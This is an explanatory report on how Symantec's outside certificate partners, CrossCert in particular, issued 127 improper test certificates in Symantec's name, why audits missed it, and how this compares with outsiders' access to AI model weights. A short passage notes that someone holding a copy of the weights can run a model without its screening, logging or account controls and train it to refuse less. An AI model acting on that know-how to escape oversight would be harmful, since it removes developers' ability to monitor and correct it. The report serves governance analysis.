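# Symantec's certificate partners and outside access to AI model weights

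## Certificates, model weights and delegated access

A certificate authority (CA) is a company that signs the certificates by which web browsers recognise websites. Symantec, an American security company, was one of the largest until 2017. Google's Chrome team wrote in March 2017 that Symantec's certificates had made up more than 30% of all valid ones in January 2015. Four outside companies could also cause Symantec's systems to issue certificates. These certificates carried Symantec's name and did not identify the partner, according to *CA/Symantec Issues*, a dossier by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Neither a website's visitors nor its owner could therefore tell who had approved them. After one partner, CrossCert in Korea, turned out to have issued 127 test certificates in breach of the rules, the browser makers agreed to withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates in stages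 through 2018. *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), by Google, gives the timetable.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), also give outsiders access that the public assumes only the developers have. Cloud companies run the models on their own machines, some customers keep a copy on their own premises, and government institutes and contractors test models with access that ordinary users lack. Readers of a model's answer cannot tell from the text whose computer produced it or which safeguards were running.

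### How a browser decides to trust a website

A certificate is a file that ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a public key. The website's operator keeps the matching private key secret. Only someone with the private key can make a signature with it, but anyone with the public key can check that signature.

RSA, a common signature scheme, shows why this works. The CA publishes two numbers, $n$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. To sign a certificate, it condenses the contents into a number $h$ and computes $s = h^d \bmod n$. The browser computes $s^e \bmod n$ and accepts the signature if the result is $h$. (Working systems first pad $h$ in a set way.) Nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid $s$ without $d$ when $n$ is large enough. But the browser's check gives the same result no matter who told the CA's machine to sign.

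A browser has a list of root certificates, each with the public key of a root CA, because it can't store every website's key in advance. The root CA signs certificates for subordinate CAs, or intermediates, and these sign the certificates of websites. Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues free certificates, keeps its root keys offline and signs website certificates with four intermediates in rotation. One of its default chains runs from the website's certificate to an intermediate named YR1, then to Root YR, a new root that the major browsers do not yet recognise, and finally to ISRG Root X1, which they do recognise.

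When a visitor opens such a site, the server sends its own certificate and the intermediate ones. The browser checks the signature on each certificate with the public key from the certificate above it, until it reaches a root on its list. It also checks the domain name and the dates, and makes the server prove that it holds the private key. If a check fails, the visitor sees a warning or an error page.

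In general a browser accepts a certificate for any domain from any CA that chains up to its list, so a bank that buys its certificate from one careful CA still depends on the care of all the others. An attacker can impersonate the bank if they obtain a certificate for its domain with their own key and control part of the path between the bank and its customers, such as a wireless network or an internet provider. The certificate passes every check, and the attacker can read the password and forward the traffic to the real bank so that the page looks normal. Ben Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* describes an attack of this kind on users in Iran, for which one mis-issued certificate for google.com was enough.

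Mis-issuance means issuing a certificate in breach of the rules, even if nobody is harmed. The rules are strict about harmless cases because website owners, as Google put it, expect CAs to issue certificates for their domains only at the owners' request. A CA can revoke a bad certificate by publishing its cancellation before it expires, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

### Who sets the rules and who checks

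The list of roots in a browser or operating system is its root store. Google defines Chrome's root program as the governance structure that sets the requirements for that list and reviews the CAs on it. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which roots to include in their own software. A CA that fails Chrome's requirements risks removal from the list, which would take away most of what a commercial CA has to sell. An earlier version of Google's policy also described limits on which of the CA's certificates Chrome accepts.

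The Baseline Requirements are the minimum rules for publicly trusted certificates. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, first put them into effect in July 2012. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* bind a CA only once browser makers adopt and enforce them. For the simplest certificate, the CA must confirm that the applicant has registered the domain or controls it. The Forum's *About the Baseline Requirements* explains that if the certificate also names an organisation, the CA must check the name and address against a reliable source, such as a government register, and confirm with the organisation that the request is genuine. Extended Validation (EV) certificates require stricter identity checks, and in 2017 browsers showed the organisation's name in the address bar for sites that used them. The rules also limit how long a certificate lasts, and so how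 long a bad one can do damage. The maximum has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029.

A WebTrust audit is an accounting firm's examination of a CA or one of its partners against published criteria. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive* requires two such audits every year, one covering general CA practice and the other covering the Baseline Requirements and network security. EV requires an additional audit. A company can pass the general audit without being tested against the Baseline Requirements. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's processes and controls met the criteria over a stated period. If the auditor found breaches, the opinion is "qualified" and lists them. Auditors work from samples, so a clean opinion does not mean they examined every certificate. The Baseline Requirements define a "delegated third party" as an outsider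 who does part of a CA's work and whose activities the CA's own audits do not cover.

Certificate Transparency (CT) makes certificates public. Engineers at Google started it, and independent organisations now run logs to which CAs submit certificates. Each log is append-only, and its entries sit in a tree of hashes, so changing an entry later would alter the value at the top and reveal the change. About 2.56 billion certificates have been logged since 2013, according to the project's site, Certificate Transparency. Anyone can search the logs, and a domain's owner can subscribe to a monitor that sends an alert when a new certificate for the domain appears. Logs let outsiders find a bad certificate, though they do not stop a CA from signing one. According to MDN's *Certificate Transparency*, they also give browser makers better evidence when deciding whether to distrust a CA. A search returns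 the name of the issuing CA, which was Symantec for certificates that its partners had approved.

### Checking, approving and signing

To issue a certificate, somebody checks the applicant, somebody approves the request, and a machine with the CA's private key signs the certificate. A registration authority (RA) is an outside party that checks applicants for a CA. Under the Baseline Requirements, an RA is not a CA "and hence does not sign or issue Certificates".

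Symantec had four registration authorities (RAs) for website certificates: CrossCert, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur. Symantec explained in *Issue T*, its own account of the program, that it had authorised trained staff at these companies to "complete all steps for authentication, review, and certificate issuance". The staff checked the applicant and approved the request, and their approval triggered the signature. The signing keys stayed on systems that Symantec operated, so in this report's terms Symantec kept custody of the keys while the RAs had the use of them.

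Between approval and signing, software screened each request for warning signs, such as a famous brand or the word "test", and held back any it flagged. RA staff who had passed Symantec's exams could clear a flag by hand. A later scan, which nobody could override, checked formal requirements such as a key of at least 2,048 bits, a permitted validity period and complete name fields. None of Symantec's examples of this scan would catch an applicant who had no right to the domain. The RA was responsible for checking that right.

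An outside company that runs a subordinate CA does all three jobs. It generates or receives a key, the higher CA signs a certificate for that key once, and the company can then sign certificates for websites without asking anyone. The higher CA can write limits into the subordinate's certificate, such as a list of permitted domains. Without such limits, the company can sign for any domain. Symantec also had partners of this kind. According to Mozilla, chosen customers in Symantec's GeoRoot program independently operated intermediate CAs at premises under their control.

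The rules on RAs have since tightened. In July 2017 the CA/Browser Forum adopted a ballot that requires CAs to do their own checks of who controls a domain. A CA may still delegate checks on an organisation's identity if it contractually binds the outside party to the relevant rules.

### What model weights are

Model weights are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, using large amounts of text and other data, until the model predicts well. The finished weights are stored in files. To answer a question, a program turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, to get a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

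This calculation doesn't require the developer, so anyone with the weights, compatible software and enough suitable chips can run the model without an account and without the developer's knowledge. The weights can be copied like any other files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Copying it takes only as long as the connection allows, even if training took months in a large data centre.

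A copy of the weights matters for safety as well as for commerce, because many safeguards are not in the weights. Training can make a model refuse certain requests, and a copy keeps that tendency. But the programs that screen inputs and outputs, the usage logs and the ability to close an account are part of the service that runs the model, so a company with its own copy can run it without any of them. The company can also train the copy further to refuse less.

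### Levels of outside access

Outsiders reach a model at one of four levels, which differ in who has custody of the weights and who controls the safeguards.

| Level of access | Custody of the weights | Nearest certificate counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Query access, safeguards on | Developer or its hosting partner | A website owner who orders a certificate |
| Query access, safeguards off | Usually the developer | One of Symantec's RAs |
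| Hosting on a partner's machines | The partner | An outside company that runs a subordinate CA for the public |
| Copy in the outsider's own facility | The outsider | A GeoRoot customer with a signing key on its own premises |

Query access means sending inputs to a model and receiving outputs without holding the weights. Any paying customer gets this access with the safeguards on. Such a customer is loosely comparable to a website owner who orders a certificate. Both send requests to a company that can refuse them, and neither gets access to the company's weights or signing key. But a certificate makes strangers' browsers trust its holder, and a model's answer has no such effect.

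A developer may switch off the screening programs for chosen testers, or give them a version of the model that refuses less, so they can find out what it can do. The mechanism is close to that of Symantec's RAs. Outsiders use the company's machines to get results that ordinary customers cannot, and the company can log each request and end the access. The comparison is also loose because RAs existed to produce certificates for the public to rely on, whereas a tester's outputs normally go into an evaluation.

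Hosting a model on another company's cloud moves the weights themselves. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, lets AWS customers query models from several developers. AWS's *Data protection* explains that after a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's software for running and training it into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, one for each developer in each region. Developers have no access to these accounts, so they cannot see the logs or customers' prompts and the models' answers. AWS presents this as a protection for customers' data, but it also prevents developers from checking those logs for misuse.

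A host of model weights resembles a subordinate CA in custody, since the host holds the weights and the subordinate CA holds a signing key. The comparison is weaker on naming, because a subordinate CA's name appears in the certificates it signs, while a host offers the model under the developer's name. In that respect a host is more like an RA, which approved certificates that were issued under Symantec's name.

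Of the four, a copy of the weights in the outsider's own facility has the closest match, which is GeoRoot. GeoRoot customers kept a signing key on their own premises and used it without Symantec's staff, just as the holder of a copy can run the model without the developer's staff. But each customer had a separate key that Symantec had vouched for, and Symantec could revoke the certificate for one key without affecting its root or its other customers. A copy of the weights is the developer's model itself, so its strict counterpart would be a duplicate of Symantec's root key, which GeoRoot customers did not get.

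## CrossCert: 127 test certificates issued in Symantec's name

CrossCert's certificates were discovered in January 2017, sixteen months after a similar discovery about Symantec's own employees. Symantec had investigated the earlier case, dismissed people over it and changed its procedures, so it had good reason to watch for improper test certificates, but the changes covered its own staff much better than they covered its partners.

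### Symantec's own test certificates

On 14 September 2015 Symantec issued a pre-certificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. A CA sends a pre-certificate to the CT logs before it issues the finished certificate, and Mozilla counts a bad one as a mis-issuance in its own right. Google found this one in the logs. It was there because Chrome had required logging for EV certificates since January of that year, according to Help Net Security's *Symantec fires employees who issued rogue Google certificates*. The pre-certificate was valid for one day, and Google did not believe anyone had used it against its users.

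Symantec wrote in its *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015), first published on 2 October, that it had discovered the problem on 18 September. (In 2017 it gave Mozilla the date 16 September, with the note "Externally reported".) It also wrote that it had reviewed more than 100,000 test certificates dating back to 1995 and found 23 that it should not have issued. Six were for Google's domains, seven for those of Opera, another browser maker, and ten for three organisations that it did not name.

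That count was far too low. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, wrote for Google that the company had found several more questionable certificates with only the CT logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec reopened its investigation and on 12 October added 164 certificates, spread over 76 domain owners. It also listed test certificates for domains that nobody had registered: 3,073 of them at first, then 2,548 a day later. (Sleevi's post has 2,458, probably with two digits swapped.)

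Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson (2015), in *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident*, posted the new lists for public discussion. Rob Stradling of Comodo, a competing CA, counted 184 certificates on a list that was supposed to have 164. Two of them had been in use on live servers in 2011 and 2013, although Symantec had written that the certificates never left its test labs and the machine used for testing. Symantec replied that it had issued those two properly. If so, they did not belong on its list of improperly issued certificates, and six weeks after the first discovery the company still could not give outsiders an accurate account of what it had issued.

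Symantec named three root causes, which Mozilla quotes in full. First, Symantec kept issuing certificates for unregistered domains after the Baseline Requirements stopped allowing them in April 2014, because it had not updated its own policy. These made up by far the largest group. Second, some quality assurance employees had access to old tools that let them request a limited number of test certificates without review by the authentication staff, who were responsible for checking applicants. Third, the authentication staff had skipped verification steps when colleagues asked for test certificates, or had requested such certificates themselves.

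The danger depended on who could have had the private keys. Symantec said the testing tool created each key in memory and destroyed it there, which would have left the certificates useless to everyone, including its own employees. But Mozilla's dossier states that Symantec's personnel would have had access to the keys. Google asked for an outside security audit to test Symantec's claim.

Symantec dismissed three employees. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Sacks Staff After Issuing Unauthorized Google Certs* quotes the company as saying that it held itself to a "no compromise" bar for such breaches and that dismissal "was the only call we could make".

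Google's response had more lasting effects. On 28 October 2015 Sleevi announced that from 1 June 2016 all certificates "issued by Symantec itself" would have to support CT, and that new ones that did not might trigger warnings in Google's products. Logging had been standard only for EV certificates. Sleevi argued that logging the other types would have revealed much more of the problem, perhaps sooner. He also asked Symantec to explain why it had missed the certificates that Google found, give a cause for each breach of the rules, and undergo a new assessment against three sets of WebTrust criteria. Mozilla adopted the logging requirement that December.

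Wilson tracked Symantec's response in *Symantec Action Items regarding misissued test certs*. The company hired the accounting firm Deloitte, which scored the roughly 2.18 million certificates active on 3 November 2015 for risk, examined the paperwork of the riskiest and sampled the rest. A few new test certificates still appeared in early 2016. Symantec said its new check on the domain names in test certificates ran after signing, too late to stop them. It moved the check to before signing, and Wilson closed the case.

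### What Andrew Ayer found

Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the CT logs for certificates with "test" or "example" in their details. On 19 January 2017 he reported roughly 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs, including Symantec, to Mozilla's security policy list. Wilson, in *Symantec*, copied the part about Symantec into bug 1334377 on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public issue tracker. Symantec later attached its written answers to the same bug.

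Ayer's strongest evidence was four certificates for example.com, all issued on 14 July 2016. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names and owns example.com, confirmed to Ayer that it had not authorised the certificates.

He had to rely on circumstantial evidence for a second group, with domains such as test.com, because speculators owned many of these domains and he could not realistically ask them. Two of the certificates covered eleven such domains at once, from test.com to test11.com. Nearly all of the eleven had different registered owners with no visible connection, so a joint request was unlikely. The fields for the applicant's identity contained values like "1" and "12". Censys, a service that scans the internet, had never detected any of the certificates in use.

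Finally, he pointed to many certificates that listed "test" as the organisation, city and province, and Korea as the country. "I doubt there is an organization named 'test' located in 'test, Korea,'" Ayer wrote.

All the example.com and test.com certificates had already been revoked when he found them. The Baseline Requirements treat a post like his as a certificate problem report, which obliges the CA to start investigating within 24 hours. Symantec determined that 127 certificates came from its systems and that CrossCert had issued every one. It disabled issuance for all CrossCert staff that evening, Pacific time. The next morning it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid, the oldest dating from 28 December. Its own staff took over CrossCert's pending and new orders without relying on CrossCert's earlier checks. Symantec also blocked new certificates from business accounts that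 CrossCert had set up until it had rechecked them.

### The 127 certificates

In its incident report of 26 January, Symantec (2017) sorted the certificates into six categories.

| Category | Number | Issued | Content | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 July 2016 | example.com, with test1.com and testexample.com | Same day |
| B | 6 | 21 October, 15 November and 15 December 2016 | "test" in the domain name | Same day |
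| C | 21 | 22 January 2010 to 23 May 2012 | Organisation given as "test" | 19 within six weeks; 2 ran until they expired |
| D | 93 | 21 October 2016 to 18 January 2017 | Organisation given as "test" | Within 30 days |
| E | 2 | 24 October 2016 | Organisation given as "test", "crosscert" in the domain names | Same day |
| F | 1 | 28 October 2016 | dev119money.com | 23 November 2016 |

CrossCert's management told Symantec that the twelve certificates in categories A, B and E were for internal tests. The other 115 were for customers. In mid-2016 CrossCert had created a service that let customers test whether browsers everywhere recognised Symantec's root before they bought a certificate in their own name. The 93 certificates in category D came from this service. CrossCert put "test" in the organisation field so that customers could easily identify the trial certificate when they wanted it revoked.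 It launched the service without consulting Symantec. According to its management, the 21 certificates from 2010 to 2012 had served the same purpose before CrossCert formally offered the service.

The single certificate in category F also came from the trial service, but it had a further mistake. The customer's domain was 119money.com, and somebody had left out the dot after "dev" in dev.119money.com. In its first set of written answers, Symantec called this a domain validation error because the name in the certificate was not a registered domain.

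Some of these certificates were more serious than others. CrossCert had no claim to example.com and did not properly complete the verification for it. For the trial certificates, it maintained that it had vetted the applicants properly and had only replaced the organisation's name with "test". If that is right, most of the 127 certificates went to people who controlled the domains, and the false information was in a field that few visitors read. But Symantec could not confirm this. On further investigation it found gaps in CrossCert's records of the checks, and Mozilla notes that the records of telephone validation were too incomplete to confirm that the work had been done correctly. The 127 are only the certificates whose wording revealed a problem, so the count is little guide to how many of CrossCert's other certificates were properly checked.

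### How the requests got through

A trial certificate started as a request entered through CrossCert into Symantec's system, with "test" as the organisation. The screening software flagged the word and held the request. Symantec had added this check for likely test certificates after the 2015 case and applied it to its partners' requests as well as its own.

CrossCert's staff could clear the flag without involving Symantec, but they needed an override from their own managers. According to Symantec's *RA Program Misissuances*, the managers authorised the overrides, the authentication staff complied, and nobody at CrossCert asked Symantec what the flags meant.

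The screen searched for strings of letters, so it would flag a request for www.flatestimate.com because "flatestimate" contains "test". A trained person was supposed to establish that the name was genuine and then override the flag. Symantec explained in its third set of answers that an RA overriding a flag was asserting that its checks had proved the flagged details accurate. No check could have proved that for an organisation called "test". CrossCert's managers were using an override meant for false alarms to let through requests that the software had flagged correctly.

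A certificate for "test" passed the later scan of formal requirements, and Symantec's machine signed it. The next day, software repeated the same checks on everything issued the day before, and this certificate passed again.

The remaining check was the log, which recorded each override. When members of Mozilla's mailing list asked whether Symantec reviewed it regularly, occasionally or at all, Symantec answered "No." Symantec argued that the screen was deliberately cautious and that most flags were false alarms and were cleared, so another cleared flag was not unusual.

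That is a fair point about any single certificate, but not about the pattern. Category D was about one certificate a day for three months, all from one partner with the same impossible organisation name. A weekly count of overrides by partner and flagged word would probably have shown the pattern before the end of 2016. Symantec conceded this when it thanked its critics for suggesting trend analysis, and it began reviewing reports of cleared flags every month.

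Three of the four example.com certificates raised no flags because the screen did not flag the word "example". By Symantec's categories, 103 certificates issued since July 2016 did raise flags. The only safeguard for the three unflagged example.com certificates was that CrossCert's staff would check whether the applicant had a right to the domain, and they did not do so properly. An ordinary-looking request for somebody else's domain would have gone through in the same way.

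One part of Symantec's description of the controls is hard to reconcile with the certificates. In its third set of answers, Symantec listed the certificate fields, which of them an RA controlled, and which flags an RA could override. The software screened the city and province for risky words, and according to the list an RA could not override a flag on either field. Yet Ayer's examples have "test" in both. Either that part of the screening did not work as described or the list was wrong, and Symantec's answers do not make clear which.

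### Why the remedies of 2015 did not reach CrossCert

By Symantec's account, CrossCert's staff had been trained in the rules, so ignorance does not explain the overrides. Staff at Symantec's partners had to pass annual exams, which Symantec revised each year, to renew the certificates that gave them access to the system. The training covered changes to the Baseline Requirements, to Symantec's own rules and to procedures after incidents at any CA. Partners could also consult an internal knowledge base with step-by-step instructions and explanations of the flags. CrossCert's staff had completed all of the training, which told them to issue only fully validated certificates and made no exception for tests, but they proceeded when their managers told them to.

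Symantec retrained its quality assurance and authentication teams on test certificates, but none of the training it added after 2015 went to its partners. When asked why it had left them out, Symantec replied that this was "an issue that pertained to a tool they could not access". Quality assurance had used that tool to obtain certificates without review, and no partner could use it.

But the tool was only one of the causes that Symantec had named in 2015. Another was that authentication staff skipped steps when the request was for a test, and Symantec had handed authentication work to CrossCert. In its third set of answers, Symantec corrected its critics by pointing out that the 2015 incident had involved more procedures than a single testing tool. That is hard to reconcile with its other answer about the tool.

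A better argument for Symantec is that its partners had no shortcut to take away, though CrossCert's conduct undermines it. Symantec's own authentication team had a special approval process for internal test certificates, and the retraining limited that process to domains that Symantec owned. The partners had never had such a process, and their instructions had always required full checks. In its second set of answers, dated 12 February, Symantec (2017) wrote that it had believed the training "was clear to all partners". But CrossCert had been issuing certificates to "test" since 2010, and after a scandal over test certificates Symantec did not ask its four partners whether they issued any.

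Some of the 2015 measures extended to the partners. Symantec's review of who held issuance privileges included the RAs, and Symantec repeated it monthly. The reviews could show whether the right people had logins, but not what they did with them. Deloitte's review could not have found CrossCert's test certificates either, since the 21 old ones had expired or been revoked by May 2013 and CrossCert issued the next ones in July 2016. Otherwise, Symantec checked its partners' work by reading their audit reports, and CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money.

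Google's requirement that Symantec log its certificates publicly from 1 June 2016 was the measure that finally worked. It covered certificates issued by Symantec itself, which included the partners' certificates because they came from CAs that Symantec operated. CrossCert issued the example.com certificates six weeks after the deadline, and they were in the public logs for six months before Ayer came across them.

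### No mark of the partner

Ayer could guess that a Korean partner was involved only because of what CrossCert had entered in the certificates. Three of the example.com certificates had "Crosscert" in the organisation field, and one of the test.com certificates also covered addresses under crosscert.com. If CrossCert had approved a certificate for a stranger's domain and filled in the other fields plausibly, nothing in the certificate would have pointed to Korea.

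Symantec had authorised CrossCert to issue certificates from five CAs that Symantec also used for its own customers. One list member sorted the test certificates by issuer and counted 99 under the Symantec name, 11 under Thawte and 4 under GeoTrust, two other Symantec brands. Anyone who searched the logs for one brand would have missed those under the others, and could not have separated CrossCert's certificates from Symantec's.

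List members asked whether any program could reliably tell, from a certificate or its chain, that CrossCert's staff had approved it. Symantec answered "No." It wrote that the most workable method was to look for Korea in the country field, but Symantec had also dealt with Korean applicants directly, so the search would return certificates that CrossCert had never handled and miss some that it had. CrossCert's published practice statement restricted the country field of website certificates to Korea, and one member had been reassured that this would at least limit the damage, but some of the test certificates had the code for Bangladesh. The RA controlled the country field, among others, and Symantec's software did not screen it.

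Mozilla says the missing mark broke no existing policy, but Symantec had chosen differently for partners that issued certificates for purposes other than websites. It gave them subordinate CAs "dedicated exclusively to their use, compartmentalizing each affiliate". If CrossCert had had one of these for website certificates, anyone could have used the logs to list its certificates in minutes, and Symantec or the browser makers could have withdrawn trust from that one CA.

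Only Symantec could distinguish CrossCert's certificates from its own, using its internal records. It traced the 127 certificates quickly, but outsiders then had to rely on Symantec, whose supervision had failed, to tell them how many others there were and which ones. Browser makers could not block CrossCert alone without a list of individual certificates from Symantec, and blocking the shared CAs would also have affected Symantec's own customers.

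The lack of separation also made the repair slow. Symantec decided to check every valid CrossCert certificate as though it were a new order, but first it had to hire and train Korean speakers. In April 2017, 10,603 of these certificates were still valid, about a third of the roughly 30,000 that Symantec's four partners had approved. In some markets, Symantec even relied on its partner's language skills and business relationships to tell customers about a revocation.

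On 12 February 2017 Symantec announced the end of the RA program. Mozilla's reviewer called the reaction "swift and comprehensive" but said it was luck that the same thing had not happened at the other three companies. From then on, Symantec's own staff were to check all identity data and control every issuance. Certsuperior, Certisign and Certisur could stay on as what Symantec called processing agents, collecting applicants' documents and leaving the decision to Symantec. Symantec did not offer CrossCert that role, but CrossCert could still resell its certificates, with no part in checking applicants.

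## Symantec's partner audits and what they missed

Symantec read its partners' audit reports but did not sample the certificates those partners approved. The Baseline Requirements allowed this under certain conditions, which the partners' audits often did not meet.

### The sampling rule and its exemption

Section 8.7 of the Baseline Requirements obliges a CA to review, at least every quarter, a random 3% of the certificates it has issued since the last review, and never fewer than one. A specialist employed by the CA must also review a 3% sample of the certificates whose details an outside party verified. But that second requirement begins "Except for Delegated Third Parties that undergo an annual audit", so a CA whose partner had a qualifying audit did not have to sample the partner's certificates.

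This wording appears in the CA/Browser Forum's *BR 1.3.0* (April 2015) and *Baseline Requirements, v. 1.5.2* (September 2017). The rule was almost certainly the same in version 1.4.1, which Ben Wilson announced in *Ballot 175 results* on 21 September 2016.

Under Section 8.4, the CA must obtain a report in which an auditor says whether the partner's work complies with the CA's policies or with the partner's own practice statement, which describes how the partner checks applicants. The 2015 edition also allowed alternatives to a report, such as the CA doing the domain check itself, but the Forum had removed them by September 2017. If the auditor concludes that the partner does not comply, the CA must stop the partner from doing the delegated work. In any case, the CA remains responsible "as if the tasks had not been delegated".

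When critics asked why it had not reviewed a partner's certificates after a bad audit, Symantec cited its "permitted reliance on WebTrust audits in lieu of BR 8.7 self-audit". It added that no CA had to review issuance when such audits took place every year.

That is right about the quarterly sample, but the same section imposes two more duties without exemption. The CA must review each partner's practices and procedures, and once a year it must "internally audit each Delegated Third Party's compliance with these Requirements". Symantec's answers describe exams, software screens and the reading of audit reports, but no internal audit of any partner. Symantec could have argued that reading an outside auditor's report counts as an internal audit, but then the internal audit requirement would add very little to the rest of the section.

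A member of Mozilla's mailing list asked whether the 2017 investigation was the first time Symantec had requested CrossCert's validation records. Symantec replied that CrossCert had to show them to its own auditor, and that Symantec had relied on that auditor's clean opinion. Symantec did not mention any earlier request.

### The four partners' audits

The Korean office of the accounting firm Ernst & Young (E&Y) audited CrossCert for the year from 1 July 2015 to 30 June 2016. It gave clean opinions on both general CA practice and the Baseline Requirements. The report listed only three of CrossCert's five issuing CAs, omitting the Thawte and GeoTrust CAs that had issued 15 of the test certificates.

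E&Y Korea first told Symantec that the audit had missed some CAs because CrossCert had not disclosed them all. It later said that CrossCert had supplied the full list but had cut the number in scope for sampling "for budgetary reasons". E&Y Korea did not mention this limit in its report. Symantec also learned that the auditor had examined only 25 certificates from the whole period. It stopped accepting audits from E&Y Korea, but it could have noticed the missing CAs much earlier, since it knew which CAs CrossCert could use and the report listed the ones audited.

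The reduced scope was a serious fault, but it doesn't explain why the auditor missed the test certificates. Most of these came from a CA that was in scope, and CrossCert had issued them outside the audited year.

According to Mozilla, before 2016 Certsuperior had been submitting WebTrust audits from a firm without a WebTrust licence. Auditors need that licence under section 8.2 of the Baseline Requirements, so the reports arguably did not qualify for the exemption from quarterly sampling, and Symantec should have been sampling Certsuperior's certificates. Symantec maintained that its compliance team had checked the auditor's licensing status for each audit it received. If the team was doing so before 2016, it is hard to see how it accepted these audits.

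Deloitte then audited Certsuperior and gave a qualified opinion. Mozilla called the audit "particularly dreadful". Deloitte reported that inadequately trained people were issuing certificates and that users outside the trusted roles had access to validation requests. The network did not separate the machines used for validation from other equipment. Certsuperior scanned only its public website for weaknesses and did so too seldom, and the people who ran the scans lacked technical skill and independence. Its published practice statement, which an auditor has to compare with the company's conduct, was illegible.

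Symantec required Certsuperior to complete a 90-day plan to fix the faults. Deloitte then audited the company again and found that it had fixed all of them as of that day. But a point-in-time audit tests controls only on one date, so this one gave no assurance about the certificates that untrained staff had approved in the preceding months. Symantec did not review those certificates until it closed the RA program.

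Whether Symantec should have suspended Certsuperior during those 90 days depends on how strictly one reads Section 8.4. The duty to stop a partner applies when the auditor's opinion is that the partner "does not comply". A qualified opinion is milder in form, because the auditor accepts the company's controls apart from the listed exceptions. But Certsuperior's exceptions included training and access, which are so basic that it would have been difficult to say what the company was still doing properly.

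Certisur had only the general WebTrust audit. According to Symantec's own records, it had never had a Baseline Requirements audit since these became compulsory. Yet on 12 February 2017 Symantec wrote that each partner's practice statement "is audited for conformity" to the Baseline Requirements. Certisur may have met the literal terms of the exemption, because the Forum's list of accepted schemes includes "WebTrust for Certification Authorities v2.0", which is the general audit. But Mozilla's policy required conformity to the Baseline Requirements, and Mozilla pointed out that Symantec could not have been assured of that without an audit against them. Symantec asked Certisur for one only during the 2017 investigation.

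Certisign had the fewest faults. Mozilla wrote that its audits "appear to be in order", apart from the 2016 one, which was overdue. Symantec was more critical of the auditor, E&Y's Brazilian office. In January 2016 Symantec had received an audit letter that gave the period as calendar year 2014 in the introduction and as both 2014 and 2015 in the conclusion. After several requests, E&Y Brazil sent a second letter, which gave 2015. Audits of periods beginning after 1 July 2014 had to use version 2.0 of the Baseline criteria, which added network security, but E&Y Brazil had used version 1.1. Symantec decided to stop accepting audits from E&Y Brazil as well.

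Certisign and CrossCert were both using practice statements dated 2012, although the Baseline Requirements call for annual updates. Symantec conceded this and pointed to a clause in both documents under which the current Baseline Requirements override anything inconsistent with them. But an employee in Seoul couldn't learn from that clause what had changed in the last year, and Symantec depended on its training and exams for that.

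### EV certificates without EV audits

All four partners could technically issue EV certificates, but none had the separate audit that EV requires. The normal procedure was to pass EV requests to Symantec, but between January 2014 and February 2015, three of the four issued EV certificates themselves a number of times. Mozilla does not name the three. Symantec never said outright that they had acted without authority. Mozilla inferred it from the missing audits and the usual procedure.

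Symantec found the certificates on its own, before the CrossCert case. It rechecked the information in them and said the original checks had met the EV rules, so there is no sign that anyone obtained a certificate for a company they did not represent. But it did not tell Mozilla at the time, and it appears to have left the partners' access unchanged. Mozilla thought Symantec should never have made it possible for companies without the audit to issue EV certificates, and should have blocked it after the first occurrence.

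The episode matters for oversight because it involved at least two companies besides CrossCert. By 2015 Symantec had seen most of its partners go beyond their role, but it continued to rely on their audits.

### Why the faults did not appear in Symantec's own audit

Browser makers usually read a CA's own audit rather than its partners' audits, and a CA with a clean opinion looks sound. Symantec's auditor examined only Symantec's own work. Each partner had its own auditor, whose report went to Symantec. Mozilla noted that a qualified opinion on a partner "does not lead to a qualification on Symantec's main audit".

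The way exceptions were reported contributed to this. In a WebTrust audit, the company's management first makes a written statement about its controls, and the auditor then gives an opinion on it. According to Mozilla, the exceptions in Symantec's 2015 audits came from management's statement, and the auditors reported them on that basis. If management left out a partner's fault, the auditor's opinion could easily omit it too. When management did declare a problem with outsiders, the auditors repeated it, as they did in 2015 for missing reports from companies that ran their own signing keys under Symantec.

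Symantec had its own rule for what to disclose about Certsuperior. It wrote that if the company had not fixed its faults, Symantec's own audit "would have reflected that" and Mozilla would have heard about them. Under that approach, a partner could fall short for a year and then pass a one-day inspection without any browser maker learning of its faults. Symantec also argued that Mozilla's policy required it to report changes in its verification procedures or ownership, and that no such change had occurred at Certsuperior.

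None of Symantec's 2016 audits includes a qualification about the state of the partners' audits. Symantec later acknowledged the deficiencies and said it had described its plan for the RA program in the cover letter to browser makers that accompanied the 2015–2016 audits. The partners were still issuing EV certificates in early 2015, but the auditors' EV exceptions for the year to November 2015 covered only test certificates issued by Symantec's staff and missing physical security records.

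In that year's Baseline audits, the auditors did report one fault more closely related to the later trouble. Symantec had failed to review application and system logs. Symantec said it had found and fixed this by January 2016, but a year later it still had no process for reviewing the log in which CrossCert's overrides were accumulating. Mozilla had received the 2015 qualifications without objecting, and it accepted that it could not fairly penalise Symantec for them afterwards.

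### What a 3% sample would have caught

The exemption spared Symantec a modest amount of work. Suppose that a partner approves a batch of certificates, that $k$ of them are bad, and that the CA draws 3% of the batch at random. Each bad certificate has a 97% chance of escaping the sample. All of them escape with a probability of about $0.97^k$, so the chance of catching at least one is

$$P \approx 1 - 0.97^k.$$

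Symantec counted about 11,600 active CrossCert certificates in early 2017. If none was valid for longer than the 39 months that Symantec's software allowed, CrossCert must have issued at least 3,600 a year on average. Quarterly samples of 3% would then have covered more than 100 certificates a year, compared with E&Y Korea's sample of 25.

| Bad certificates | Chance that a 3% sample includes at least one | Chance that 25 out of 3,600 include at least one |
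|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 4 (as many as named example.com) | 11% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 7% |
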